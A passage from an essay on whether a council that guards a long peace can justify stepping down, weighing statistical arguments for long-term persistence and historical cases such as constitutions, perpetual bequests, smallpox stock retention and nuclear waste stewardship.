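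A councillor who thought the future wasn't hers to direct never promised a good result, so the vote doesn't prove her wrong. But while the right of the living to run their own affairs plausibly covers risks that people take with their own lives, it is hard to see how it could cover enslaving somebody else. Jefferson himself enslaved hundreds of people, so it matters who counts among "the living". People not yet born also have no vote. If the assembly abolished elections, it would bind its successors just as the council had refused to bind its own. Respect for later generations can therefore be a reason to stop one of them from doing what it wants.

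A councillor who favoured sharing power knew she was taking a risk, and one terrible outcome doesn't prove that the risk was unreasonable. But even the neighbour with the noise music wasn't allowed to torture anyone in his garden, and a similar limit on the assembly requires somebody strong enough to enforce it. Courts, the other cities, or soldiers who refused to fight might be able to do this instead of the old council. If the councillors can see that such people exist and could act in time, they have a strong case for stepping down. If there is nobody like that yet, the councillors need to help put an enforcer in place before they leave.

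## What evidence could justify confidence that a state will last

A councillor who votes to stand down because she expects the peace to last needs evidence that it will. If the chance of the peace ending is the same every year, that chance must be about one in 100 million or lower for her to be 99% sure of another million years.

Her most obvious evidence is that nothing has gone wrong for 1,000 years. Under the statistical rule of three, an event that hasn't happened in *n* trials has a chance per trial below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 quiet years, the upper bound is 0.3% per year. If the risk were higher, the peace would have had less than a 5% chance of lasting this long. But at exactly 0.3% per year, a peace lasts only about 333 years on average. The bound is 300,000 times the rate she needs, and it would take a record of 300 million quiet years to lower it to that rate.

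The rule of three ignores anything else she knows. Suppose she started out giving a 10% chance to a negligible hazard and a 90% chance to a hazard of one in 1,000 per year. The peace had about a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years under the higher hazard and was sure to last under the negligible one. After 1,000 quiet years, the probability of a negligible hazard is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.37), or about 23%. After 5,000 quiet years it is about 94%, which would make her equally confident that the peace will last another million years, 200 times the length of the record.

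This works only because she considered no hazard rates in between. Suppose she still gives 10% to a negligible hazard but splits the other 90% equally among annual rates of one in 1,000, one in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

| Quiet years so far | Probability of a negligible hazard, with one alternative | With three alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 23% | 13% |
| 5,000 | 94% | 18% |
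| 385,000 | Over 99.9% | 94% |

If the peace had a one in 100,000 chance of ending each year, 5,000 quiet years would hardly be evidence against a risk that small, but the peace would have only about one chance in 22,000 of lasting a million years. An observer's confidence in the distant future therefore depends mostly on the probabilities she initially gave to different hazards too small to notice, and a few thousand years of peace can't show whether those probabilities were reasonable.

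### Predicting from age alone

In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott III proposed a way to predict how long something will last from its age alone. If you come across something at a random moment in its life, you are equally likely to be at any point between its beginning and its end. There is a 50% chance that you are in the first half, in which case it has at least as long to go as it has lasted so far. More generally, the chance that it lasts at least another *Y* times its present age is 1/(1 + *Y*). There is a 95% chance that its remaining life is between 1/39 and 39 times its present age.

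For the council's peace, that means between 26 and 39,000 more years. By the same rule, the chance that it lasts another million years is 1 in 1,001. The peace would have to be 99 million years old before the councillor could use the rule to be 99% sure that it would last a million more.

The physicist Carlton Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that the rule doesn't justify even these modest predictions. Gott's reasoning is fine when you don't know something's age, but once you do, you should take what you already believed about its total lifetime, rule out lifetimes shorter than its current age, and rescale the probabilities of the rest. If the peace depends entirely on a treaty that expires after 1,200 years, a councillor in year 1,000 knows that 200 years remain, but Gott's rule gives the peace a 50% chance of lasting at least another 1,000.

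Caves concludes that the rule suits only things with no identifiable time scale. One of his examples is the Chicago White Sox, who by 1996 hadn't won baseball's World Series since 1917. Gott predicted with 95% confidence that they would next win it between 1999 and 5077. His rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005, while giving every team an equal chance each year would have made it 26%. They won in 2005. One win proves very little, but knowing that there are about thirty teams and one title a year is more informative than knowing how long a team has gone without winning. The councillor knows a lot about her peace too, such as how often the cities quarrel and how long people remember the last war.

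The Lindy effect is a similar idea about things that don't wear out, such as technologies. It says that the longer they have lasted, the longer we should expect them to go on. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) expresses expected remaining life as a fixed multiple of present age, and derives from this that lifetimes follow a power law. If the multiple is one, the council's peace can expect to last another 1,000 years on average. The chance that it lasts at least another *Y* times its present age is 1/(1 + *Y*)², which is 25% for another 1,000 years and about one in a million for another million years. A few extremely long lives raise the average, so most such peaces would end sooner than the average suggests.

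Gott's rule and the Lindy effect both require the hazard to fall with age. Caves pointed out in an earlier paper, also called *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, that Gott's rule amounts to a hazard of one divided by the age, or 0.1% per year for a peace that has lasted 1,000 years. If the hazard is constant, long survival is no evidence of further survival. For some things the hazard rises with age, which is why a healthy 60-year-old shouldn't expect to live another 60 years.

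Some hazards fall with age. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) measured how long different kinds of Wikipedia content survive, and found that the hazard fell with age in every group. Its figures for the opening sentences of articles imply that a sentence ten times as old as another faces less than a quarter of the hazard. The paper attributes the fall in the most changeable material to selection, since the facts that remain after many edits are those that editors have repeatedly approved.

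Selection can produce this pattern even if nothing becomes safer. Fragile sentences disappear early, so the average hazard among the survivors drops. Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* notes that the estimate of a single hazard drops in the same way if the hazard is constant but unknown. In the councillor's calculation with one alternative, her estimate of the chance that the peace ends in the coming year falls from 0.09% to about 0.006% after 5,000 quiet years. It falls because she has become more confident that the peace was always strong, even though the peace is no stronger than before.

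### Peace with and without the council

Editors looked after the Wikipedia sentences and a council looked after the peace, so their survival doesn't show that they would have lasted without oversight. This is a bigger problem for the councillor's argument than the shortness of her record.

Two hypothetical civilisations each have a council that guards the peace. In the turbulent one, a plot that could end the peace arises about once a century, and the council stops 99 out of 100 of them. In the calm one, such plots arise only once in 10,000 years, and the council never stops any. With the councils in place, each civilisation has a one in 10,000 chance per year of losing its peace, and so about a 90% chance of 1,000 years of peace.

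If the council leaves, the calm civilisation still has a 90% chance of lasting another 1,000 years, while the turbulent one has about one chance in 22,000. Both were equally likely to produce the record the councillor has, so she can't tell from it which one she lives in, and another 50,000 quiet years under the council wouldn't help.

Software engineers have a version of this problem. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that when people speak loosely of a program's reliability, they mean its reliability in a particular environment. The same operating system may crash far more often at one site than at another. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in a different one, and dissolving the council would change the environment of every city at once.

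She may learn more from the council's files than from the length of the peace. If the files describe ten plots that inspectors uncovered and stopped, she probably lives in the turbulent civilisation. Empty files are harder to interpret. Perhaps nobody wanted to attack, or perhaps would-be attackers expected to be caught and never began.

The most useful evidence would be cases where the council missed a danger and something else stopped it. If inspectors overlooked a secret weapons workshop but its workers refused to continue, that would be some evidence that the peace can survive without inspectors. The council would lose this evidence if it recorded only its own successes.

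### What a trial withdrawal could reveal

The council could also experiment. Suppose it has fifty cities and withdraws its inspectors and judges from ten of them for fifty years, while keeping the power to send them back. It should choose the ten by lot, because testing only the friendliest cities would provide little evidence about the others.

A trial of ten cities over fifty years would provide 500 city-years of evidence. If a city without inspectors had a 2% chance of a serious crisis each year, the chance that all ten would avoid one would be about 1 in 24,000, so the trial would almost certainly reveal a risk that high. The council would also learn what the cities did in its absence, such as whether they took their disputes to court or started hiring soldiers.

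However, even if the trial has no failures, the rule of three only puts an upper bound of 0.6% per city per year on the failure rate. A true rate of one in 100,000 would still be a thousand times the hazard that the councillor can accept for the whole peace, but the trial would have only a 0.5% chance of showing any failures at that rate.

The trial could also fail to detect slow dangers. People who grew up under the council may keep its habits for life and teach some of them to their children, so the worst effects of leaving might not begin until the third or fourth generation. And a trial with ten free cities and forty supervised ones cannot show what would happen if all fifty began to arm against each other.

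A longer and larger trial would reduce these problems, but it wouldn't help much against a patient enemy. Anyone who hopes to conquer the other cities has a good reason to behave until the council can no longer come back. As long as the trial is reversible, the council's power to return may be what keeps the peace. The trial would test life with fewer inspections, but it wouldn't show whether peace would last without a council.

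### Tarsney's model of fading effects

An improvement does little for the distant future unless it lasts. Tarsney models how much this matters. In the model, someone raises the chance that the world is in a good state at a certain date, hoping that it will then stay good when it would otherwise have stayed bad.

Later events can cancel the difference an earlier effort made, either by destroying the good state it secured or because something else would have brought that state about anyway. In Tarsney's main example, the good state is the existence of an intelligent civilisation. A lethal pathogen could wipe out the people whom the effort had saved. Or, if people had died out, another intelligent species could have evolved and taken their place. Tarsney calls these "exogenous nullifying events" and assumes that they occur at a constant rate *r*, so the chance that none has happened by time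 *t* is e^(−*rt*).

If people never leave the solar system, the expected value of the effort is

*V* = *pv* ∫₀ᵀ e^(−*rt*) d*t* = *pv*(1 − e^(−*rT*))/*r*

Here *p* is the increase in the probability of being in the good state at the start, which Tarsney sets at 1,000 years from now, *v* is the value per year of being in the good state instead of the bad one, and *T* is the latest date at which the difference could still matter. If people settle other stars, he adds to *v* a term that grows roughly with the cube of time, because the settled region expands in three dimensions.

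He compares spending $1 million on preventing pandemics with spending it on public health in poor countries, which he estimates would provide 10,000 years of healthy life. He deliberately chooses assumptions that disfavor the pandemic project. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of all the work humanity will do in the next 1,000 years. He assumes that devoting all that work to survival would raise the chance of surviving by one percentage point, so *p* is two in 100 trillion. He sets *v* at six billion years of healthy life per year and *T* at 500 million years. In the version with space settlement, people spread at a tenth of the speed of light and the average star supports 300 million people.

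The hardest number to estimate is *r*. Tarsney is fairly confident that it is below 1% per year, but sees no clear reason to rule out one in 100 quintillion. He observes that surviving the next 1,000 years would suggest that the threats aren't extremely severe, but wouldn't show how small they are. He therefore reports results for a wide range of values for *r*. In this table, an entry of 1 means that the pandemic project does as much good as public health.

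| Cancelling events per year | Chance of none in a million years | Value if people stay near Earth | Value if people settle the stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Practically zero | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 37% | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% | 1.2 | 450 billion |

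The pandemic project is the better choice if *r* is below about 0.0135% per year with space settlement, or about 1.2 in 100 million without it. The second threshold is very hard to meet, but it depends on his pessimistic assumptions. If $1 million reduced the risk by one in 10 billion, and the future solar system held a hundred times as much value as Earth does today, the project would be the better choice without space settlement whenever *r* was below about 0.6%.

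Nobody knows *r*, so Tarsney also asks what happens if we give low values of *r* only a small probability. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that people will settle the stars and, if they do, one chance in 1,000 that *r* is one in a million or less. The combined probability is one in a million, but that still makes the pandemic project at least 47 times as valuable as public health. If he also allows a one-in-a-million chance that settlers use whole stars to power vast numbers of happy simulated minds, the figure rises to about 160 billion.

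Tarsney is uneasy about this result because the whole comparison depends on a tiny probability, and no available evidence could show whether that probability should be a thousand times smaller. One anonymous reviewer suggested that the chance of the scenario with simulated minds might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney thinks this estimate is overconfident, which seems right, but the disagreement shows how much the answer depends on judgement.

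The council's peace probably has a higher *r* than Tarsney's example, since a war could end it without ending humanity. Tarsney also expects reforms to institutions and values to be easier to undo than extinction, and easier for someone else to achieve later. If the council had not made peace, the cities might have done so themselves a few centuries later.

Anjay Friedman, Bryce Woodworth and Chris Lonsberry, who criticised a draft of the paper in 2022, object that it assumes 1,000 years of persistence before it begins to analyse persistence. They think ten years is a plausible limit on how far ahead people can predict complex events, so anyone who doubts long-term influence will already have rejected the argument. Tarsney could answer that *p* is the change in the chance of being in the good state 1,000 years from now, so it allows for everything that might go wrong before then. That is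 correct, but estimating *p* then requires the same difficult prediction. He calls his value for *p* a very safe lower bound, though he derives it from a guess about what all of humanity could achieve. As Friedman and colleagues point out, spending $1 million might also make things worse, and nobody will be able to compare the result with a world where the money went elsewhere.

### How long present trends stay useful

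In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, the economist Matt Clancy (2024) examines whether faster science is worth the danger. To do this, he needed to know how far ahead he could rely on past trends. He assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes too much for those trends to predict a policy's effects, so on average they stay useful for about 50 years.

Clancy gets the 2% per year by adding three estimates: 1.6% for AI that transforms society, 0.3% for a major break in how the economy grows, and 0.08% for human extinction from causes other than AI. The AI figure corresponds to a 27.5% chance that AGI arrives by 2043, so it should go up if AGI now looks closer. Clancy also looked at a tournament on existential risks, where the predictions of forecasters and specialists implied a much lower chance of such a change, 0.05% to 0.7% per year. He thinks this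 range is probably too low, partly because the forecasts covered only catastrophes and explosive economic growth.

| Chance per year that past trends stop being a guide | Chance that they are still a guide in 100 years | In 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 95% | 61% |
| 0.7% | 50% | 1 in 1,100 |
| 2% | 13% | 1 in 600 million |

These numbers estimate the yearly chance that past trends stop being a guide, which is different from the chance that the peace ends. A civilisation could go through a change that made all its old statistics useless and still be at peace. Clancy was also writing about the present world, and a civilisation already used to AI might change much more slowly. But even at 0.05% per year, past trends would almost certainly stop being a guide within a million years. The councillor needs a reason for confidence that doesn't depend on the future resembling the past in every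 relevant way.

### Arguments from how the peace works

The calculation for the five-copy archive was based on how errors arise and how the daily vote removes them, so it gave good reason to expect the archive to last a billion years, even though nobody has observed one for that long. The councillor might be able to make a similar argument that the peace will last. Perhaps defence has become so much easier than attack that no city could gain from war, and the laws of physics rule out any weapon that would change this.

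An argument like that might be wrong, but it could justify far more confidence than 1,000 quiet years. It could also apply after the council has gone, because it explains what would keep the peace without one.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to take this into account. When an expert calculates that a disaster has a certain probability, the number is really the probability of the disaster if the expert's argument is sound. The full probability is

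P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks very solid, so it is assumed to have only a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. If it does contain one, the chance of the catastrophe is assumed to be one in 1,000. The total chance is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is mistaken.

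Suppose the councillor has an argument that the peace has only a one in 10,000 chance of ending within a million years. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and that if it is, the peace has a 90% chance of ending. The total chance that it ends is then about 4.5%, so she can be about 95.5% confident that it will last. Years of work to lower the argument's figure from one in 10,000 to one in a billion would raise her confidence by only about a hundredth of a percentage point.

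Her confidence in a million years of peace is therefore little higher than her 95% confidence in the argument. It could be much higher if she had other good reasons to expect the peace to last.

Ord and colleagues suggest checking an argument's theory, model and calculations separately. For the archive, the theory explains how majority voting corrects errors, the model includes the assumption that bits flip independently, and the calculation turns this into a number. If the councillor's argument has a 98% chance of using an adequate theory, a 95% chance of applying it through an adequate model, and a 99% chance of correct arithmetic, it has only about a 92% chance of being sound.

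The three researchers support those low figures for careful work by citing a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. They also mention a search routine in the standard Java libraries that worked for nine years before somebody found that it failed on very large lists. A plan for lasting peace could have the same sort of fault, and work well until the civilisation grew past a size its founders never considered.

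The councillor can be more confident if she finds a second argument that doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. If each has a 5% chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is only 0.25%. But independent arguments are hard to find. For example, an argument based on the ease of defence and another based on the lack of any motive for war could both fail if somebody discovered a cheap way to destroy a city anonymously.

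### Why testing can't finish the job

Someone who argues that a state will last might hope to test that argument until hardly any doubt is left. Engineers have tried to do this with software that people's lives depend on. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini note, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But by the rule of three, engineers would need three billion hours of running time without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to be 95% confident that they had met the requirement.

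Software testers could finish testing sooner by running thousands of copies of a program at once. The council has only one civilisation, and trying out the peace in ten cities isn't the same as running ten copies of the world.

Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a military-style command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units of running time after 40 failures and repairs, and 1,054 after 130. That estimate grew less than fourfold, while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold.

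The faults that cause the most trouble usually appear first, so later repairs tend to help less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A program with 1,000 such faults fails every five years on average, and repairing the fault behind the latest failure lowers the failure rate by only a thousandth. A repair can also introduce a new fault. Similarly, a civilisation might have a thousand unlikely routes to war, and a law that closes one might open another.

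Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that their basic message still holds, though they never meant to set one numerical limit for every system. By then, fast computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, and the main worry was more often whether the test itself was trustworthy. A council that simulated a million years of history would likewise need evidence that the simulated people behaved like real ones, and running the simulation for longer wouldn't provide it.

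Their most useful suggestion for the councillor is that good design practice and mathematical proof are evidence that a program has no faults at all, rather than direct evidence that it fails at some particular low rate. They call the probability that it has no faults its "probability of perfection". If there is an 80% chance that the peace has no way of failing, she can be at least 80% confident that it will last for a million years, or a billion, without having to measure a hazard of one in 100 million.

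Some testing would still help her. Suppose she puts the other 20% of her belief on a one in 1,000 chance of failure each year. If the peace then lasted 1,000 years without a guardian, she could be about 92% confident that it had no way of failing. But if she put that 20% on a yearly chance of one in 100,000, she would still be only about 80% confident. Testing could rule out the obvious mistakes in her argument, but she would have to rely on the argument itself to rule out the rest.

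A very good argument, together with some experience of peace without an overseeing council, might make it reasonable to be 80% or 90% confident that peace will last a million years. Confidence of 99.9% seems much harder to justify. It would require several independent arguments, each excellent, about a civilisation that will contain people and inventions we can't imagine.

### A good bet is not a reason to believe

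The value of a very long peace isn't a reason to believe that it will last. It may be a good reason to work for the peace without that much confidence, since even a small chance of success could be worth a great deal.

In Tarsney's model, if people settle the stars and *r* is one in 100,000 per year, the pandemic project is worth 33,000 times as much as public health, but its effect has only a one in 22,000 chance of surviving for a million years. Similarly, a $1 raffle ticket with a one in 1,000 chance of winning $5,000 is well worth buying, but the buyer would be foolish to rely on winning.

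Suppose the council's peace has a 99% chance of ending within a century after the council leaves, and a 1% chance of lasting a billion years. On average it lasts about 10 million years. A councillor who cares about the average would be right to spend a lot of money on raising the 1% to 2%, even though she can't honestly tell the citizens that their great-great-grandchildren will live in peace, because they almost certainly won't.

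## How long human arrangements have outlasted their founders

A councillor who isn't sure of her argument for a lasting peace can look at how other people's attempts to bind the future turned out. National constitutions are a good place to start, because their founders usually want them to last and political scientists have counted them.

### Constitutions

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) traces the constitutional history of every independent state except the United Kingdom from 1789 to 2006. It counts 792 new constitutions, of which 192 were still in force. It treats a constitution as having ended when its country formally suspended it or replaced it without following its amendment rules. By that definition, the US Constitution replaced the Articles of Confederation rather than amended them, because its drafters ignored the Articles' amendment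 procedure.

By one estimate, the average constitution lasted 17 years. An estimated half end by the age of 18, only 19% reach 50, and about 7% end before the age of two. The average is 32 years in Western Europe but only about 12 in Latin America and 10 in Africa. It fell from 21 years up to the First World War to 12 since then. In *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, Ginsburg and Melton (2014) cite a later estimate of 19 years and report that only 14 of more than 900 constitutions have reached 100.

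A constitution's yearly risk of ending peaks at around ages 10 and 35 and doesn't seem to settle down until nearly 50. Too few constitutions last beyond that age for us to say much about the risk afterward.

Elkins and colleagues trace most replacements of constitutions to a leader who wants more power than the existing one allows. Brazil's 1934 constitution, for example, barred President Getúlio Vargas from re-election in 1938. In 1937 he declared it void and issued another that suited him better. In Elkins and colleagues' statistical analysis, defeat in war, coups, shifts towards authoritarian rule and new constitutions in neighbouring countries all raised the risk that a constitution would end.

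The most useful finding for the council is that constitutions last longer when they are easier to amend. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average has a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that is one standard deviation harder to amend. The risk of the constitution ending is about 0.7% per year in the first case and 4% in the second. This is probably because a leader who can legally change an awkward rule has less need to throw out the whole document.

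The estimate allows for differences in wealth, ethnic division and democracy, but countries choose their own amendment rules, and those that choose easy ones may also differ in ways the analysis misses. The American constitution, the oldest of all, is very hard to amend. Judges have kept it usable by reinterpreting it, and constitutions that let courts do this also tend to last longer.

Flexibility also makes it easier to remove safeguards. In the 1990s and after, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia obtained amendments that let them stand for re-election. Their countries' constitutions survived without the original term limits, which may have been what the founders cared about most.

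Norway's constitution of 1814 is a happier example. Scholars have counted 316 amendments to it, made in 67 years. The amendments turned a monarchy with real power into a parliamentary system, gave women the vote, and lifted the original bans on Jews and Jesuits entering the country. Ginsburg and Melton think this flexibility may be the main reason the constitution survived. Although the founders' arrangement has changed, Norwegians still regard the constitution as theirs and celebrate the day it was adopted.

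A constitution's lifespan can also be a poor guide to whether anything valuable persisted. The Dominican Republic has had 29 constitutions since 1844, mostly under authoritarian rule, so its way of governing stayed much the same as the documents changed. In Chile, by contrast, General Pinochet's 1980 constitution outlived his dictatorship and, after heavy amendment, served a democracy. If the council left a charter behind, its successors might maintain peace long after abandoning the charter, or go to war while it was still in force.

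Even a flexible constitution would have about one chance in 1,250 of lasting 1,000 years if its risk of ending stayed at 0.7% per year.

### Money left for ever

People have also tried to control the future by leaving money for a fixed purpose. The evidence comes mostly from individual cases and court rulings, which show how such arrangements change but not how long they typically last.

In medieval England, a rich man could endow a chantry, which paid priests to say masses for his soul for ever. Many chantries had lasted for generations by the time of the Reformation. In 1547 Parliament dissolved more than 2,000 chantries and guild chapels, because the new religious authorities thought the masses were superstition and the Crown wanted the money. The founders had funded their chantries with land, about the safest investment available, but they could not make later rulers share their beliefs.

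English judges were already suspicious of private attempts to tie up property. If a landowner could decide who would hold his estate for the next ten generations, none of those heirs could sell it, divide it or borrow against it, however much their circumstances changed. The judges also shared some of Jefferson's dislike of rule by the dead. Starting with a case in 1682, they developed the rule against perpetuities. In its classic form, the rule requires a gift to settle on its recipient, if it ever does, within 21 years of the death of somebody who was alive when the gift was made. This lets a man provide for his children and for grandchildren he will never meet, but not for an indefinite line of heirs. Several American states have since abolished the rule or relaxed it so much that a family trust can run for centuries.

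A charitable trust can last for ever, but if its purpose becomes impossible or impractical, a court can choose a similar one. Lawyers call this cy-près, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible".

Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left money to turn public opinion against slavery. While his relatives were fighting over the will, the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery. In 1867 the highest court in Massachusetts redirected the money to helping people who had been enslaved. Jackson would probably have approved, but the court had to infer his wishes, and a more hostile court could have reached a different answer.

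Benjamin Franklin was more successful than most founders at getting his timetable followed, but the funds he set up long outlasted their original purpose. When he died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend to young tradesmen who had finished their apprenticeships, with instructions covering the next 200 years. Both funds lasted until about 1990, and Boston's had grown to around $5 million. But apprenticeships of the kind he knew had disappeared long before then, and the managers had found other uses for most of the money.

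### Smallpox

Smallpox eradication is one case in which people secured a good outcome and then stopped most of the work that produced it. The disease killed up to 30% of the people who caught it. The last natural case was in 1977, the World Health Assembly declared it eradicated in 1980, and countries soon stopped vaccinating the public.

Nearly half a century later, smallpox hasn't come back, mainly because the virus infects only humans and people who recover don't go on carrying it. Once the last chain of infection ended, no animal population could reintroduce it. The same approach wouldn't work for a disease such as rabies, which lives in wild animals.

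People have still taken some precautions against smallpox, however. In 1978 a medical photographer in Birmingham died of an infection that had almost certainly come from a laboratory in her building. Governments later confined the known stocks of the virus to two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, and have argued for decades about whether to destroy them.

The World Health Organization (WHO) first planned to destroy the smallpox virus stocks in 1993, according to The Scientist's *WHO punts on smallpox*, but put this off under pressure from the United States and other rich countries. In 1996, according to WHO, its member states set a new date of June 1999. One month before that date, they voted to keep the stocks until 2002 at the latest, which WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2000) calls "temporary retention". In May 2002, the World Health Assembly's *Smallpox eradication*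 (2002) authorised a "further, temporary" retention because the research wasn't finished, and the stocks still exist.

Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the United States and Russia wanted to keep their stocks of the virus so they could go on studying vaccines in case the disease returned, while other countries wanted the virus gone. According to a later WHO report, by 2016 synthetic biology had made it possible to create the virus from publicly available information, so destroying the two stocks would no longer guarantee that it was gone for good.

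Someone therefore still has to monitor the live virus. The Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research, which WHO set up in 1999, oversees all work with it. WHO inspects both laboratories every two years. Its inspectors visited the Russian one in November 2025, and WHO (2026) reported on an inspection of the American one in April and May 2026.

The council could learn from how countries did this. They stopped mass vaccination, the most expensive part of the work, once they had a good explanation of why they no longer needed it. They kept a small, specialised effort aimed at the routes by which the disease could return, and they kept the ability to make vaccine so that they could reverse part of the decision.

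Stopping smallpox vaccination could make a new outbreak worse, because most people born since about 1980 have no immunity. The council's departure might have a similar effect. If the cities went centuries without a crisis and forgot how to deal with one, peace could become less likely to return after a war, even as wars became rarer.

### Nuclear waste

People disagree explicitly about whether to stop watching over nuclear waste, some of which stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. Some would put it in deep rock, fill in the tunnels and leave. Others would keep it within reach and have each generation look after it.

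Edwards and Del Tredici (2013) argued for the second option on behalf of the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a campaign group. Ontario Power Generation wanted to bury waste from the province's 20 reactors less than a mile from Lake Huron. The waste didn't include used fuel, but some of it was very long-lived. Edwards and Del Tredici had no objection to an underground store that people could monitor and reopen, but they opposed sealing it. A leak might go unnoticed for a long time, and the people who found it might not know what was down there or have the means to deal with it.

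Under a proposal called "rolling stewardship", each generation would pass on its knowledge of the nuclear waste and enough resources to keep managing it. The handover might include a ceremony every 20 years and a thorough re-examination of the waste. The stewards would repackage the waste as containers improved, and continue until someone found a way to destroy it or make it harmless.

The review panel asked for examples of stewardship that had lasted beyond one or two generations. Edwards and Del Tredici admitted that these were hard to find. Most of their examples were places where disposal had gone wrong, such as the Asse II salt mine in Germany, and people had to look after the waste unexpectedly. These cases offer little evidence that stewardship can last, though they are good evidence that disposal can fail.

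They also pointed out that Canada's plan for used fuel allowed for up to 300 years of monitoring, and asked why, if stewardship could work for 300 years, it couldn't work for another 300. This argument has the same problem as the generations of trained protectors. If stewards hand over every 20 years and each handover has a 99% chance of success, the chain has about an 86% chance of surviving 300 years. Over 24,000 years, the half-life of plutonium-239, its chance is about 1 in 170,000. A broken chain needn't be a disaster, since later people could rediscover the site and start again. But they might do so only after something had leaked, and waste left accessible for repackaging would be easier to disturb in the meantime.

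The case for sealing nuclear waste in rock is that it doesn't depend on anyone's good behaviour. Governments fall and budgets run out, but some rock formations have barely changed in hundreds of millions of years. Supporters often cite Oklo in Gabon, where natural nuclear reactions took place in uranium ore nearly two billion years ago and much of the resulting waste has hardly moved since. Sealing also spares later generations the cost of looking after waste from electricity they never used.

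Edwards and Del Tredici reply that nobody can check a prediction about the next few hundred thousand years, and that digging a repository disturbs the rock it relies on. Oklo is also less representative than it looks, because geologists can study only the deposits that stayed in place, and any that leaked away may have left nothing to find. Still, engineers can choose rock with the features that held Oklo together, but they have no control over which governments will exist in 10,000 years. Sealing therefore seems the better choice for the very long run, provided that those doing it take their time and watch the site closely first.

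American rules combine the two approaches. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Assurance requirements* cover the disposal of used fuel and other long-lived waste, except at sites under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has its own rules. Operators should maintain active controls, such as guarding the site, for as long as practicable. But when they calculate whether the site will contain the waste, they may not count on those controls for more than 100 years. The calculation has to cover 10,000 years, so it must show that the site would be safe unguarded for 99% of that time.

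Warning signs and archives get a little more credit. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Passive institutional controls*, which applies to a repository in New Mexico, lets regulators accept that signs and archives will make people less likely to dig there by mistake, but only for up to several hundred years. Operators may never assume that warnings will prevent digging altogether.

The 100-year limit prevents designers from using future guards to justify a bad site. It doesn't predict that the guards will leave. A council could apply the same rule to itself by asking whether the peace would hold if its successors lost interest after a century, while still encouraging them to stay interested. That test would be hard to pass, because a peace has no physical barrier like the rock around the site.

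The dispute in Canada continues. Ontario Power Generation dropped its repository plan in 2020, after the Saugeen Ojibway Nation voted against it, but the country now plans a repository for used fuel. The Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility responded to the new plan in *CCNR's Initial Comments on NWMO's DGR Proposal* (2026).

### What kept them going

Smallpox has stayed out of circulation mostly because of physical facts, and supporters of sealing hope that rock will likewise contain nuclear waste. Both goals are narrow, since they require only that a particular virus stay away from people or that particular atoms stay where they are. Peace between fifty cities involves what people want and believe, so physical facts are much less likely to secure it, unless defence becomes so easy that no city could gain by attacking.

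Norway's constitution, the custody of the smallpox stocks and Jackson's fund all lasted because people kept deciding to continue them, often in a changed form. Norwegian politicians removed rules that the constitution's founders had wanted, governments found new reasons to keep the virus, and a court gave Jackson's money a new purpose. If the council's peace survives in this way, the councillors should expect their successors to reinterpret it, and may not recognise the result.

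Other arrangements survive only in name. Elkins and colleagues acknowledge that their method can count a constitution as surviving after it has stopped having any practical effect. The average of 17 years may therefore overstate how long constitutions limit power in practice.

Lists of very old institutions make survival look easier than it is. Clark Kerr, a president of the University of California, counted about 85 institutions in the Western world that dated from before 1520 and still existed in recognisable form. About 70 of them were universities. Their survival may not reflect anything the council could copy, because some institutions can last this long by chance. If Europeans had founded 10,000 institutions in 1520, and each had a 1% chance of ending every year regardless of how anyone ran it, about 66 would still have existed 500 years later.

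Learning what helps an institution last requires studying the failures too. Ginsburg and Melton count 37 constitutions written between 1789 and 1814, and only the American and Norwegian ones are still in force. France alone had reached its seventh by the end of 1814. Someone who looked only at the two survivors, both over 200 years old, might conclude that people of that period were unusually good at writing constitutions. The finding about flexibility is more trustworthy than advice drawn from survivors alone, because it comes from comparing constitutions that lasted with ones that didn't.

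### Whether the old causes of failure will continue

The council might have tools that no earlier founder had. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that the failures of past governments aren't strong evidence that stability will be impossible in future. They suggest how each of four causes of those failures could disappear.

| Past cause of instability | Example | How it could disappear |
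|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government leaves no foreign powers |
| Ageing and death of leaders | New leaders changed communist policy in the Soviet Union and China | Medicine stops ageing, or AI systems govern |
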